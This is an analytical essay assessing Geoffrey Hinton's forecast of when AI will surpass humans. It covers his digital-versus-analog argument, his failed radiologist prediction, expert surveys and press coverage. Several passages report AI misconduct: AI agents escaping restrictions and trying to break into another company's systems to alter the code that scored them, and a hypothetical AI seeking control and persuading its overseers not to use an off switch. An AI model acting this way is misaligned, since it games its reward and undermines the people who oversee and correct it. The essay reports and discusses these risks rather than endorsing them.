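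The drawback is that early layers receive no feedback from later ones. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), the method effectively trains a series of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one network with many. The 2023 follow-up, *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, reproduced Hinton's results on handwritten digits and tried the method on film reviews. Both tasks are far smaller than training a language model.

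Hinton had looked for a brainlike alternative to backpropagation, the method he helped make famous, and found one that worked but much less well. Meanwhile, his colleagues working on digital systems were training PaLM. In his Cambridge abstract, Hinton wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware." Working out what an analog machine would have to give up also showed him how much a digital one gains from copying its weights. Rothman writes that he came to this view "regretfully".

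The inference has a gap, because the abstract's phrase "yet found" covers only the learning procedures that researchers have discovered. The human brain uses one that scales to 100 trillion connections on about the power of a light bulb, but nobody has worked out what it is. Hinton was comparing the best digital method, after decades of work and billions of dollars, with what a few researchers had managed for analog hardware. The comparison shows which kind of machine engineers can build now, which is what matters for a forecast about machines, but it doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is worse.

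The remaining trade-off is between energy and permanence. Hinton concluded that digital is preferable if energy is available, according to *Frontiers of AI*, online notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025. Stored weights survive even if every computer that ran them is destroyed, and anyone who builds a new one can start the system again. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us", Hinton said at EmTech. Books also outlive their authors, but every reader has to learn the contents from scratch.

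Permanence means that a system never has to learn anything twice, so its gains accumulate. It also makes the system harder to get rid of, but not more intelligent. Energy use is a limit, since the world could not power eight billion machines at a megawatt each, though it can feed eight billion human brains. But fewer machines would be needed if each held the knowledge of thousands of people.

### From a better kind of intelligence to a date

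Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't establish when AI will reach human level. It compares what digital systems and brains can do or could do, without measuring how fast digital systems are improving or how far they have to go. In the Cambridge abstract, three weeks after the tweet, Hinton wrote only that digital computation "may soon" be much more intelligent than people.

Most of the argument was just as true in 1986. The weights in neural networks then were already numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers could have copied them, averaged them and kept them for ever. Anyone who concluded at the time that digital intelligence had more potential than the brain would have been right, in Hinton's view, but still wrong to predict superhuman machines within 20 years.

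Computers were too slow in 1986. Hinton worked out for Rothman that if he had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the best AI hardware of 2023 could have caught up in under a second. Those 38 years contain 1.2 billion seconds, so hardware had become more than a billion times faster, which is about 30 doublings, or one every 15 months. Hinton used the comparison to explain why James Lighthill, whom the British government hired in the early 1970s to assess AI, had been reasonable to write the field off. People then assumed that computers might get a thousand times faster, but not a billion. This rate of improvement can help estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but the ability to copy weights can't.

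This argument probably shortened Hinton's forecast indirectly. His old forecast was long partly because he thought researchers would first have to discover how the brain learns and then build that into their systems, and nobody could say how many decades that might take. Once he decided that backpropagation on digital hardware might already be the better method, he could drop that step, the slowest one, and shorten his forecast without a new estimate of the speed of progress.

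To replace his old forecast with a new one, Hinton needed some idea of how fast AI was improving. The closest he came to giving one was his advice to Metz to compare AI five years ago with AI now and project the difference forward. This method is vague, because the result depends heavily on whether you add the change again or multiply by it. For example, by the number of connections, a measure Hinton liked to quote, OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million in 2018, and he credited the models of 2023 with about a trillion.

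- **Adding.** The difference is almost a trillion, so 2028 brings two trillion, and a model gets as many connections as the brain after nearly 500 years.
- **Multiplying.** The number grew about 8,500 times, so 2028 brings 8,500 trillion, and a model passes the brain in about two and a half years.

Neither is a sensible forecast of intelligence. Hinton himself says a model needs far fewer connections than a brain, and the connection counts that developers publish have grown by far less than 8,500-fold since 2023, though the models have become much more capable. As the example shows, anyone following the advice still has to choose what to measure, decide what kind of curve it follows, and know what level counts as smarter than people. Hinton relied on his impression for all of this rather than a calculation, though his impression has some value because he had watched the field for 50 years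 and had just seen a model explain jokes.

If the five-year rule did shape his range, the range can naturally be read as one to four more rounds of change as large as the one from 2018 to 2023. He never said he got the numbers that way.

Acquiring knowledge is also different from being intelligent, though the Cambridge abstract moves from one to the other in half a sentence. In May 2023 Hinton acknowledged that people were still better at reasoning. Knowing a thousand times as much as a person would not by itself close that gap, although the example of the doctor with 100 million patients shows how more data can improve judgement. AI's progress in reasoning since then has largely answered the objection. Hinton said in November 2026 that AI was already smarter than almost all mathematicians at mathematics, in an interview on the PBS programme *Firing Line* that the Chinese site Guancha translated.

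In that interview he also gave different evidence for the date. He said he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years off, but that people inside the big technology companies had told him they were very worried it might come within the next few years. He added that AI now wrote nearly all the code at Anthropic and was making research there much faster. Unlike his points about sharing and immortality, this evidence concerns the pace of progress and so bears on the date. It is also second-hand, unlike his argument about weights.

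### From smarter to dangerous

Smarter machines alarm Hinton because he doesn't expect them to simply do as people ask. His argument starts with sub-goals, the smaller tasks a system must be able to set itself to carry out a complicated one. Some sub-goals help with nearly everything. More money, computing power and freedom to act would be useful both to a system that books holidays and to one that looks for new drugs. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control", he told Rothman. A system could therefore seek control without being malicious or ambitious, as long as it recognises that control helps it complete its task.

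LeCun disagrees. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone, not intelligence, and that it should be relatively easy to give machines objectives that agree with ours. Hinton partly agrees. Machines did not evolve, so they have no inherited drives, and he suggested in the MIT abstract that this should make them less prone to religion and war. But his argument doesn't rely on a drive to dominate. A machine could seek control because it helps achieve a goal, just as a chess program tries to control the centre of the board because that helps it win. LeCun's stronger point is about objectives. If designers can make a system that values staying under human control more than finishing its task, it won't develop the sub-goal of gaining control. He and Hinton disagree about how hard that is.

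By 2026 Hinton could point to behaviour of the kind he had predicted. He described on *Firing Line* how AI agents had escaped their restrictions, communicated with one another and tried to break into another company's systems to alter the code that scored their work. Controlling the scoring was a shortcut to the reward. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, although it fell far short of taking over the world.

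Hinton thinks a system that wanted control would not need robots or weapons, because it would have been trained on every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote, and could talk people into handing control over. At EmTech he compared people facing a much smarter persuader to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise they can refuse both. He objects to an emergency off switch for the same reason, since a superintelligence would give the person in charge of it excellent reasons not to press it. That works only if the person listens. A switch that operates automatically, or that several people control without talking to the machine, would be harder to defeat by persuasion, though somebody still has to design it and decide when it applies.

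The last step in Hinton's argument is his old observation, repeated to GZERO Media (2025), that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. This is weak evidence, because nearly all the examples are animals, and no animal designed the species that came to rule it, whereas people would build the AI.

Hinton now hopes developers will build something like a maternal instinct into AI, and he told *Firing Line* he thinks this may be possible. A baby gets its far more intelligent mother to do a great deal for it because she cares about it, and he knows of no other good example of a less intelligent being having such influence over a more intelligent one. He said companies currently train their systems to be very clever and obsessed with reward.

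## How much the forecast should count as evidence

Hinton never published a calculation behind his dates, so most people who heard them had to decide how far to trust him. In Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, a panellist at a Toronto AI conference complained that people there took superintelligence "for fact based on Hinton's word alone". The panellist accepted that Hinton knows how neural networks work, but doubted his interpretation of what they are doing.

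An expert's opinion is evidence only if the expert would have said something else had the facts been different. For example, a flu diagnosis is uninformative if the doctor gives it to every patient. Hinton's forecast is more informative than an opinion he had always held, because he shortened it by decades. The Associated Press article *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him as telling MIT Technology Review that year, "I have suddenly switched my views". But anyone who relies on the switch has to accept that Hinton, with the same expertise, was badly wrong about the date either before or after it.

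### Expertise

Hinton knows as much as anyone about why neural networks learn. That helps him judge whether a method can work, but it helps him much less in predicting when it will. The date also depends on how fast chips get cheaper, how much investors will spend and how many ideas are still missing, and people don't learn those things by designing learning algorithms. Hinton had the right method in 1986, but he could not have known how much faster computers would have to get before it worked well.

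Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questioned a different part of his expertise. On 3 May 2023 she suggested on Twitter that instead of asking AI researchers when machines would become "smarter than people", "perhaps we should be asking cognitive scientists", who know something about human intelligence. Hinton replied the next day, "I am a cognitive scientist."

Hinton's retort was accurate and a good one, but it addressed only his credentials. Mitchell's more important objection was that "smarter than people" means little without an account of what human intelligence consists of, and Hinton had not given a test for it. Still, cognitive science could at best define human-level intelligence, which would leave open how fast machines are approaching it.

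Some evidence suggests that people who work on AI forecast it better than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But the test favours optimists, because people who habitually expect fast progress look skilled when progress is fast. A slow 18 months might have reversed the ranking.

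Even experts' forecasts can miss by decades. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The proof came less than two years after the survey, rather than the 29 years the researchers had expected. They were forecasting their own technology, and the question had a fairly clear answer.

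### His record and the radiologists

Hinton's great success as a forecaster was backing neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them a dead end. That is strong evidence that he can tell a promising idea from a poor one. It is weaker evidence that he can predict dates, because his bet was that the method would work and didn't depend on when. His record also partly reflects selection, since researchers who stick just as stubbornly to ideas that fail don't win the Turing Award or get asked by newspapers for forecasts.

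Hinton has little track record of predicting dates. In the online forum question *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, the person asking could name only one prediction, about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images.

In 2016, at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The podcast Data Skeptic also recorded his hedge, "it might be ten years", which later retellings often drop. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling too.

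In 2016, Hinton argued that a program could get far more experience than any doctor. He made almost the same argument at EmTech in 2023, using the example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. The argument is reasonable as a claim about learning, but it led him to a bad forecast about radiologists in 2016.

Hospitals went on hiring:

- The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.
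- Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 1,470 of the jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days.
- American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists in 2025, 4% more than the year before, as Gans notes.
- The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

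Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school. If programmes had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training them, fewer would have started work from about 2021, and the shortage would now be worse.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the reading of images, from his prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the prescription depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators behave, and on what radiologists do all day. They spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach, and some carry out procedures. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped to make scans cheaper and faster, so doctors order more of them. Gans and two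 co-authors knew far less about neural networks than Hinton did, but they studied radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines* and made the better forecast, that people would keep several roles in it, at least in the short and medium term.

Hinton conceded part of this to the New York Times in May 2025, saying he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he considered himself wrong on the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

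The defence is only partly convincing. Hinton said that deep learning would "do better", which fits image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job. Even the narrower claim, whose ten-year window ended in November 2026, has a mixed record. As of 2025, most of the programs in use checked for a single finding in a single kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz warns that a program that beats a skilled colleague on average will still make some mistakes that no person would.

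"Wrong on the timing but not the direction" is also an awkward excuse for someone whose most famous forecast is a date. But the radiology mistake doesn't show that he always expects too much too soon. In 2015, a year before he called the future of radiology "completely obvious", he had put human-level AI no earlier than 2070, which he now thinks was decades too late. Because the two errors run in opposite directions, a listener can't correct his forecasts simply by moving them earlier or later. The errors do suggest adding a wide margin on both sides, as Hinton himself did in 2023 when he gave a 15-year range "without much confidence".

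Gans argues that radiologists were the canary in the coal mine, and that since they still have work, other workers can be more confident about their jobs. That may hold for AI that does single tasks, but payment rules as well as rising demand have protected radiologists. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who supplied the 10% figure, makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, which could do all the tasks in a job. Hinton's later forecast is about that kind of AI, so the health of radiology is evidence about his judgement but little evidence of when such a system will arrive.

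### Bengio's agreement and LeCun's dissent

Hinton's forecast would carry more weight if other experts had reached it separately. Bengio also shortened his forecast in the same period. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades, possibly within a few years. That summer he gave the same range as Hinton, 5 to 20 years.

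The match is partly a sign that the two forecasts are not independent, since Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who had watched the same chatbots appear in the same few months. Bengio's forecast therefore adds less evidence than an independent one would. It mainly suggests that Hinton didn't misread what they both saw, which makes it less likely that his change of mind was a personal quirk, due to his age or to his disappointment with analog hardware.

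Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had seen the same chatbots and was not alarmed. He told reporters in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", the BBC reported. He said computers would become more intelligent than people, but not for many years, and that if a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". LeCun ran AI research at Meta, which was investing heavily in the technology, but his objection that machines learn inefficiently doesn't depend on his employer.

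LeCun and Hinton disagreed more about how soon machines would overtake people, and how hard it would be to keep those machines safe, than about whether it would happen. Anyone who counts Hinton and Bengio as two votes for a short timeline has to count LeCun as one against. Newspaper coverage made that difficult, because a pioneer who becomes alarmed is more newsworthy than one whose views haven't changed.

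By 2026 Hinton's forecast had become even less independent. He said on *Firing Line* that he was relying partly on what people inside the technology companies had told him. Someone who has already heard from those people would count their opinion twice by treating Hinton's forecast as fully separate evidence.

### Incentives and the quarrel with Jensen Huang

Hinton had little to gain from a short forecast when he first gave one, telling CBS "20 years or less" while Google still employed him. Since then he has gained a lecture series and an audience of senators and prime ministers, and it would be embarrassing to tell them the danger had receded. This is a reason to give his original change of mind slightly more weight than his later repetitions of the forecast.

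In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said of AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. His suspicion is reasonable about company heads, who might hope that regulation will hold back their rivals, but Hinton doesn't run a company. Huang's company sells AI chips and would suffer badly from a slowdown, so if we discounted views because of motives, we would have to discount his first.

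That same week, Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe. Constantin reports that Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Huang said in the interview that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, including the one about radiologists.

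Huang was wrong to say "all". Hinton was right about neural networks, and Nvidia owes much of its fortune to that. His students trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics cards. Most of Hinton's forecasts that specify a date also haven't reached it yet. Huang had a point about the 10% figure, however, and Hinton had already granted it the previous month, when he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess" because there wasn't enough evidence to calculate them.

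Hinton answered in the Guardian in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to one another, "and it's all happened".

With the bus analogy, the question becomes what someone should do if Hinton's number is even roughly right. His estimate could be ten times too high and most people would still wait for the next bus. His reply fails only if the risk is practically nil, and Huang would need to know far more about future machines to be sure of 0% than Hinton needs to make a wild guess at 10%. But waiting for another bus is a small inconvenience, while delaying AI would delay whatever good it does. Huang also said that frightening predictions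 do harm, such as putting young people off college. The radiology forecast gives that some support. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worried such talk would discourage medical students from entering a field already short of doctors.

Klein had asked about the danger of AI, not when it would reach human level. Huang's point about radiologists is the only part of his attack that counts as evidence against Hinton's forecast of 5 to 20 years.

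### Surveys of other researchers

On the day of Hinton's tweet, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, wrote that "most AI researchers think the notion of AI ending human civilization is baloney." Hinton replied two days later that "for a long time, most people thought the earth was flat" and asked what Domingos planned to do to stop a much smarter machine from manipulating people into giving it control.

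Hinton's analogy was a weak answer to a good question. Majorities are sometimes wrong, but that is no reason to think a particular minority is right. It is also an odd argument from someone whose warning got so much attention because he was an expert. Hinton could have challenged the premise instead. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers that October, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. So about a third of all respondents were optimists who still took the danger seriously, before counting any of the pessimists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

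AI Impacts' surveys are the best comparison for Hinton's dates. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They answered between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly identical questions to a larger group. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable.

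| Survey or forecast | Sample | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | All occupations fully automatable | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |
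| Hinton's tweet, May 2023 | One person | "Digital intelligence overtaking us" | 2033, on the lognormal reading |

The samples are whole surveys; only some respondents got each question.

Hinton expected human-level AI sooner than the typical researcher did, but his forecast was not far from the field's. His range ends in 2043, four years before the date in the 2023 survey. The researchers' combined answers also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, before his range begins. In his later Romanes Lecture, he gave a 50% chance within 20 years, almost the same as their forecast.

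Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI also moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, after hardly changing for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey. The obvious candidates to explain the later shift are ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton was reacting to the same events as his colleagues, only more strongly. Some of them may also have been reacting to him, because the 2023 survey took place five months after he left Google.

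These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is made of tasks, yet in 2023 researchers put the date for every occupation 69 years after the date for every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had a similar gap. The 69-year gap is more than twice the size of Hinton's change of mind, which was about 29 years on the lognormal reading. The combined dates also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and merge the curves, and both steps require judgement.

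### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how far one person's change of mind should move someone else. The listener starts with a probability that human-level AI is close, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is the probability that Hinton would change his mind if human-level AI were close, divided by the probability that he would do so if it were not. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

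In May 2023, a listener who knows little about AI thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be smarter than people by 2043.

- A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.
- She guesses that Hinton would have had a 40% chance of changing his mind like this if AI were close, and a 20% chance if it were not. The ratio is 2.
- Her new odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%.

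Another listener also starts at 20%, but he has used GPT-4 and already taken its abilities into account.

- Given those abilities, he isn't very surprised that Hinton changed his mind, whether or not AI is close. He guesses 60% if it is and 50% if it is not, a ratio of 1.2.
- His new odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%.

Someone who hadn't seen the evidence behind Hinton's forecast was right to react to it more strongly than someone who had seen most of it. Nearly everything he cited was public by the time he spoke. The forecast summarized that evidence for the first listener, but the second could learn only from whatever Hinton added.

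The first listener can next consider Bengio. If his change of mind were independent of Hinton's and just as informative, it would double her odds again, to 1, which is a probability of 50%. If he was mostly reacting to the same chatbots, a ratio of 1.1 might be fairer, and her probability would rise only to 35%. LeCun has not changed his mind, which would be a little more likely if human-level AI were far off. A ratio of 0.8 for that would lower her probability from 35% to 31%, slightly below what it was after she considered Hinton alone.

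The result depends on guesses, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose ratios to get it. But the example shows how much Hinton would have had to know for his word to settle the matter. To move the first listener from 20% to 90%, he would have to be 36 times as likely to change his mind in a world where human-level AI was close as in one where it was not. His record, which includes telling a conference to stop training radiologists, is not good enough to support that ratio.

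### The forecast in December 2026

Hinton's range doesn't begin until May 2028, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. On the lognormal reading, he gave AI only about a 3% chance of overtaking people by now. It hasn't, but he and a sceptic who gave it no chance both expected that, so the result doesn't support one over the other. The pace of progress is more informative.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take a little over six more doublings. If the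 trend held, models would get there in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028, a few months after Hinton's range begins.

The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked, and human intelligence includes more than the ability to complete a year-long programming task. METR also tried models on work that needs judgement. It had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can repeatedly train a model on problems whose solutions a computer can check, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

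The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness in tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, it reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They are much more capable than the models of 2023, which made mistakes on questions about feathers and bricks, but they can't yet replace a good research assistant and so have not overtaken people in any general sense.

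In mathematics, however, even Hinton underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the late spring of 2026 he reportedly predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came within months, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. By November Hinton considered AI better than almost all mathematicians. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so mathematics may be the worst field for predicting progress in others. But in 2023 most people would have named it as a test of real intelligence.

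Most forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and models did so in April. The exception was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, later raised that estimate to 75%. At 65%, they calculated, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. Progress has thus been slower than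 one of the boldest forecasts but faster than nearly all the others, and Hinton's range begins at about the date that bold forecast gives once adjusted for the slower pace.

Human-level AI could also arrive sooner than Hinton forecast. METR's staff spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises their central estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra,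 who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would be before Hinton's range begins, and on the lognormal reading he gave AI only about an 8% chance of overtaking people by the end of 2027.

Other well-informed people still disagree by more than a decade. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since a minimal AGI would arrive well before a machine that can do every job. But despite his late median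 date, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is higher than the 15% that Hinton's 2023 tweet implies, on the lognormal reading, for the vaguer event of machines overtaking people by then.

All this suggests that Hinton revised his forecast in the right direction. Expecting human-level AI in 30 to 50 years sounded sensible in 2022, but is now much harder to defend than expecting it in 5 to 20. People who moved their forecasts towards his in 2023 have done better so far than those who kept to the survey dates, though some were lucky, because they changed their forecasts by much more than one man's impression could justify.

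The range itself is weak evidence because it is so wide. Hinton's forecast would be correct whether machines overtake people in 2029 or in 2040, and a government would need very different plans for those two dates.

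## What weight the episode carried in public debate

Hinton's resignation drew a great deal of attention and made the idea of an AI catastrophe harder to dismiss. Its effect on what politicians discussed is less clear, because other people were telling them much the same thing in the same months. He has had little visible effect on law, even since winning the Nobel Prize.

### News coverage

Journalists were already writing about AI far more than usual when Hinton left Google. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. They also used software to label what each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a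 risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Multiplying the two figures gives the number of articles that mentioned danger:

- Before ChatGPT: 132 × 37.7% = about 50 a month.
- After ChatGPT: 842 × 44.8% = about 377 a month.

That is more than seven times as many. Nearly all of the increase came from growth in the total number of articles about AI, since the share that mentioned danger grew by only about a fifth.

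The tone did get darker, with warnings tripling as a share of the labels. Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences and judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier ones and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the change involved specific abuses, such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences.

Only the last of those twelve months came after Hinton resigned, so the figures can't show how much he contributed. They do suggest that his timing was good. His gloomy remarks in The New Yorker in 2015 had drawn much less attention.

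Hinton's fame also gave the episode weight. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. They also cite a study of four news outlets in which Cade Metz, who broke the story of the resignation, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles. A few reporters and experts produced much of what the public read about AI, and Metz and Hinton were among them.

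By June Hinton was one of many people warning about AI. Heaven wrote in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that hundreds of scientists, business leaders and policymakers had spoken up. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched the Nexis newspaper database on 8 June and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned existential risk and AI. Newspapers were then reporting a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years, far sooner than any date Hinton had given.

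Other worries about AI got more news coverage than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common of six kinds, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where articles about short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT and those about long-term risk only modestly.

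### Whether the date came through

Most people heard Hinton's warning without his forecast. He did not tweet his range of 5 to 20 years until 3 May, so coverage on the first two days could not include it, and the resignation was no longer new when he did. Reporters who wanted to quote him after that could choose between a vivid warning and a forecast that spanned 15 years and came with a disclaimer.

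Journalists who printed a date often left out Hinton's uncertainty or reported only the earliest part of his range. The most extreme example is the Danish headline that AI would kill everyone in three years.

### The statement of 30 May 2023

Four weeks after the resignation, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers listed Hinton first among the signatories. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio also signed, but LeCun did not.

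The pause letter in March had made a specific demand, which gave people who shared the worry a reason not to sign. The May statement asked for no pause or law and gave no date. David Krueger, the AI researcher who suggested the format, wanted one sentence that a broad group could accept. The organisers said they hoped to make it easier for people to speak up about extreme risks, which people still found difficult.

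Hinton's name was useful because critics could much less easily suspect a retired professor of commercial motives, although he had an investment in Cohere. They could suspect Altman and Hassabis of advertising how powerful their products were, or of inviting regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk while running Google's AI laboratory, so Hinton could evidently have signed it without leaving. Hinton's departure may have made it easier for Hassabis to sign, but Google had also let Hinton call extinction "not inconceivable" on television in March.

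Hinton probably did not change the minds of the best-known signatories. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton more plausibly influenced people who had private doubts, or who had assumed the subject was science fiction because nobody of his standing took it seriously. This influence is hard to trace because people seldom say who changed their minds.

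AI Impacts' surveys give a rough measure of how AI researchers' views changed around the time of Hinton's warning. In the summer of 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in October 2023, five months after the warning, although researchers had moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 years earlier, bringing them closer to Hinton's view of the timing.

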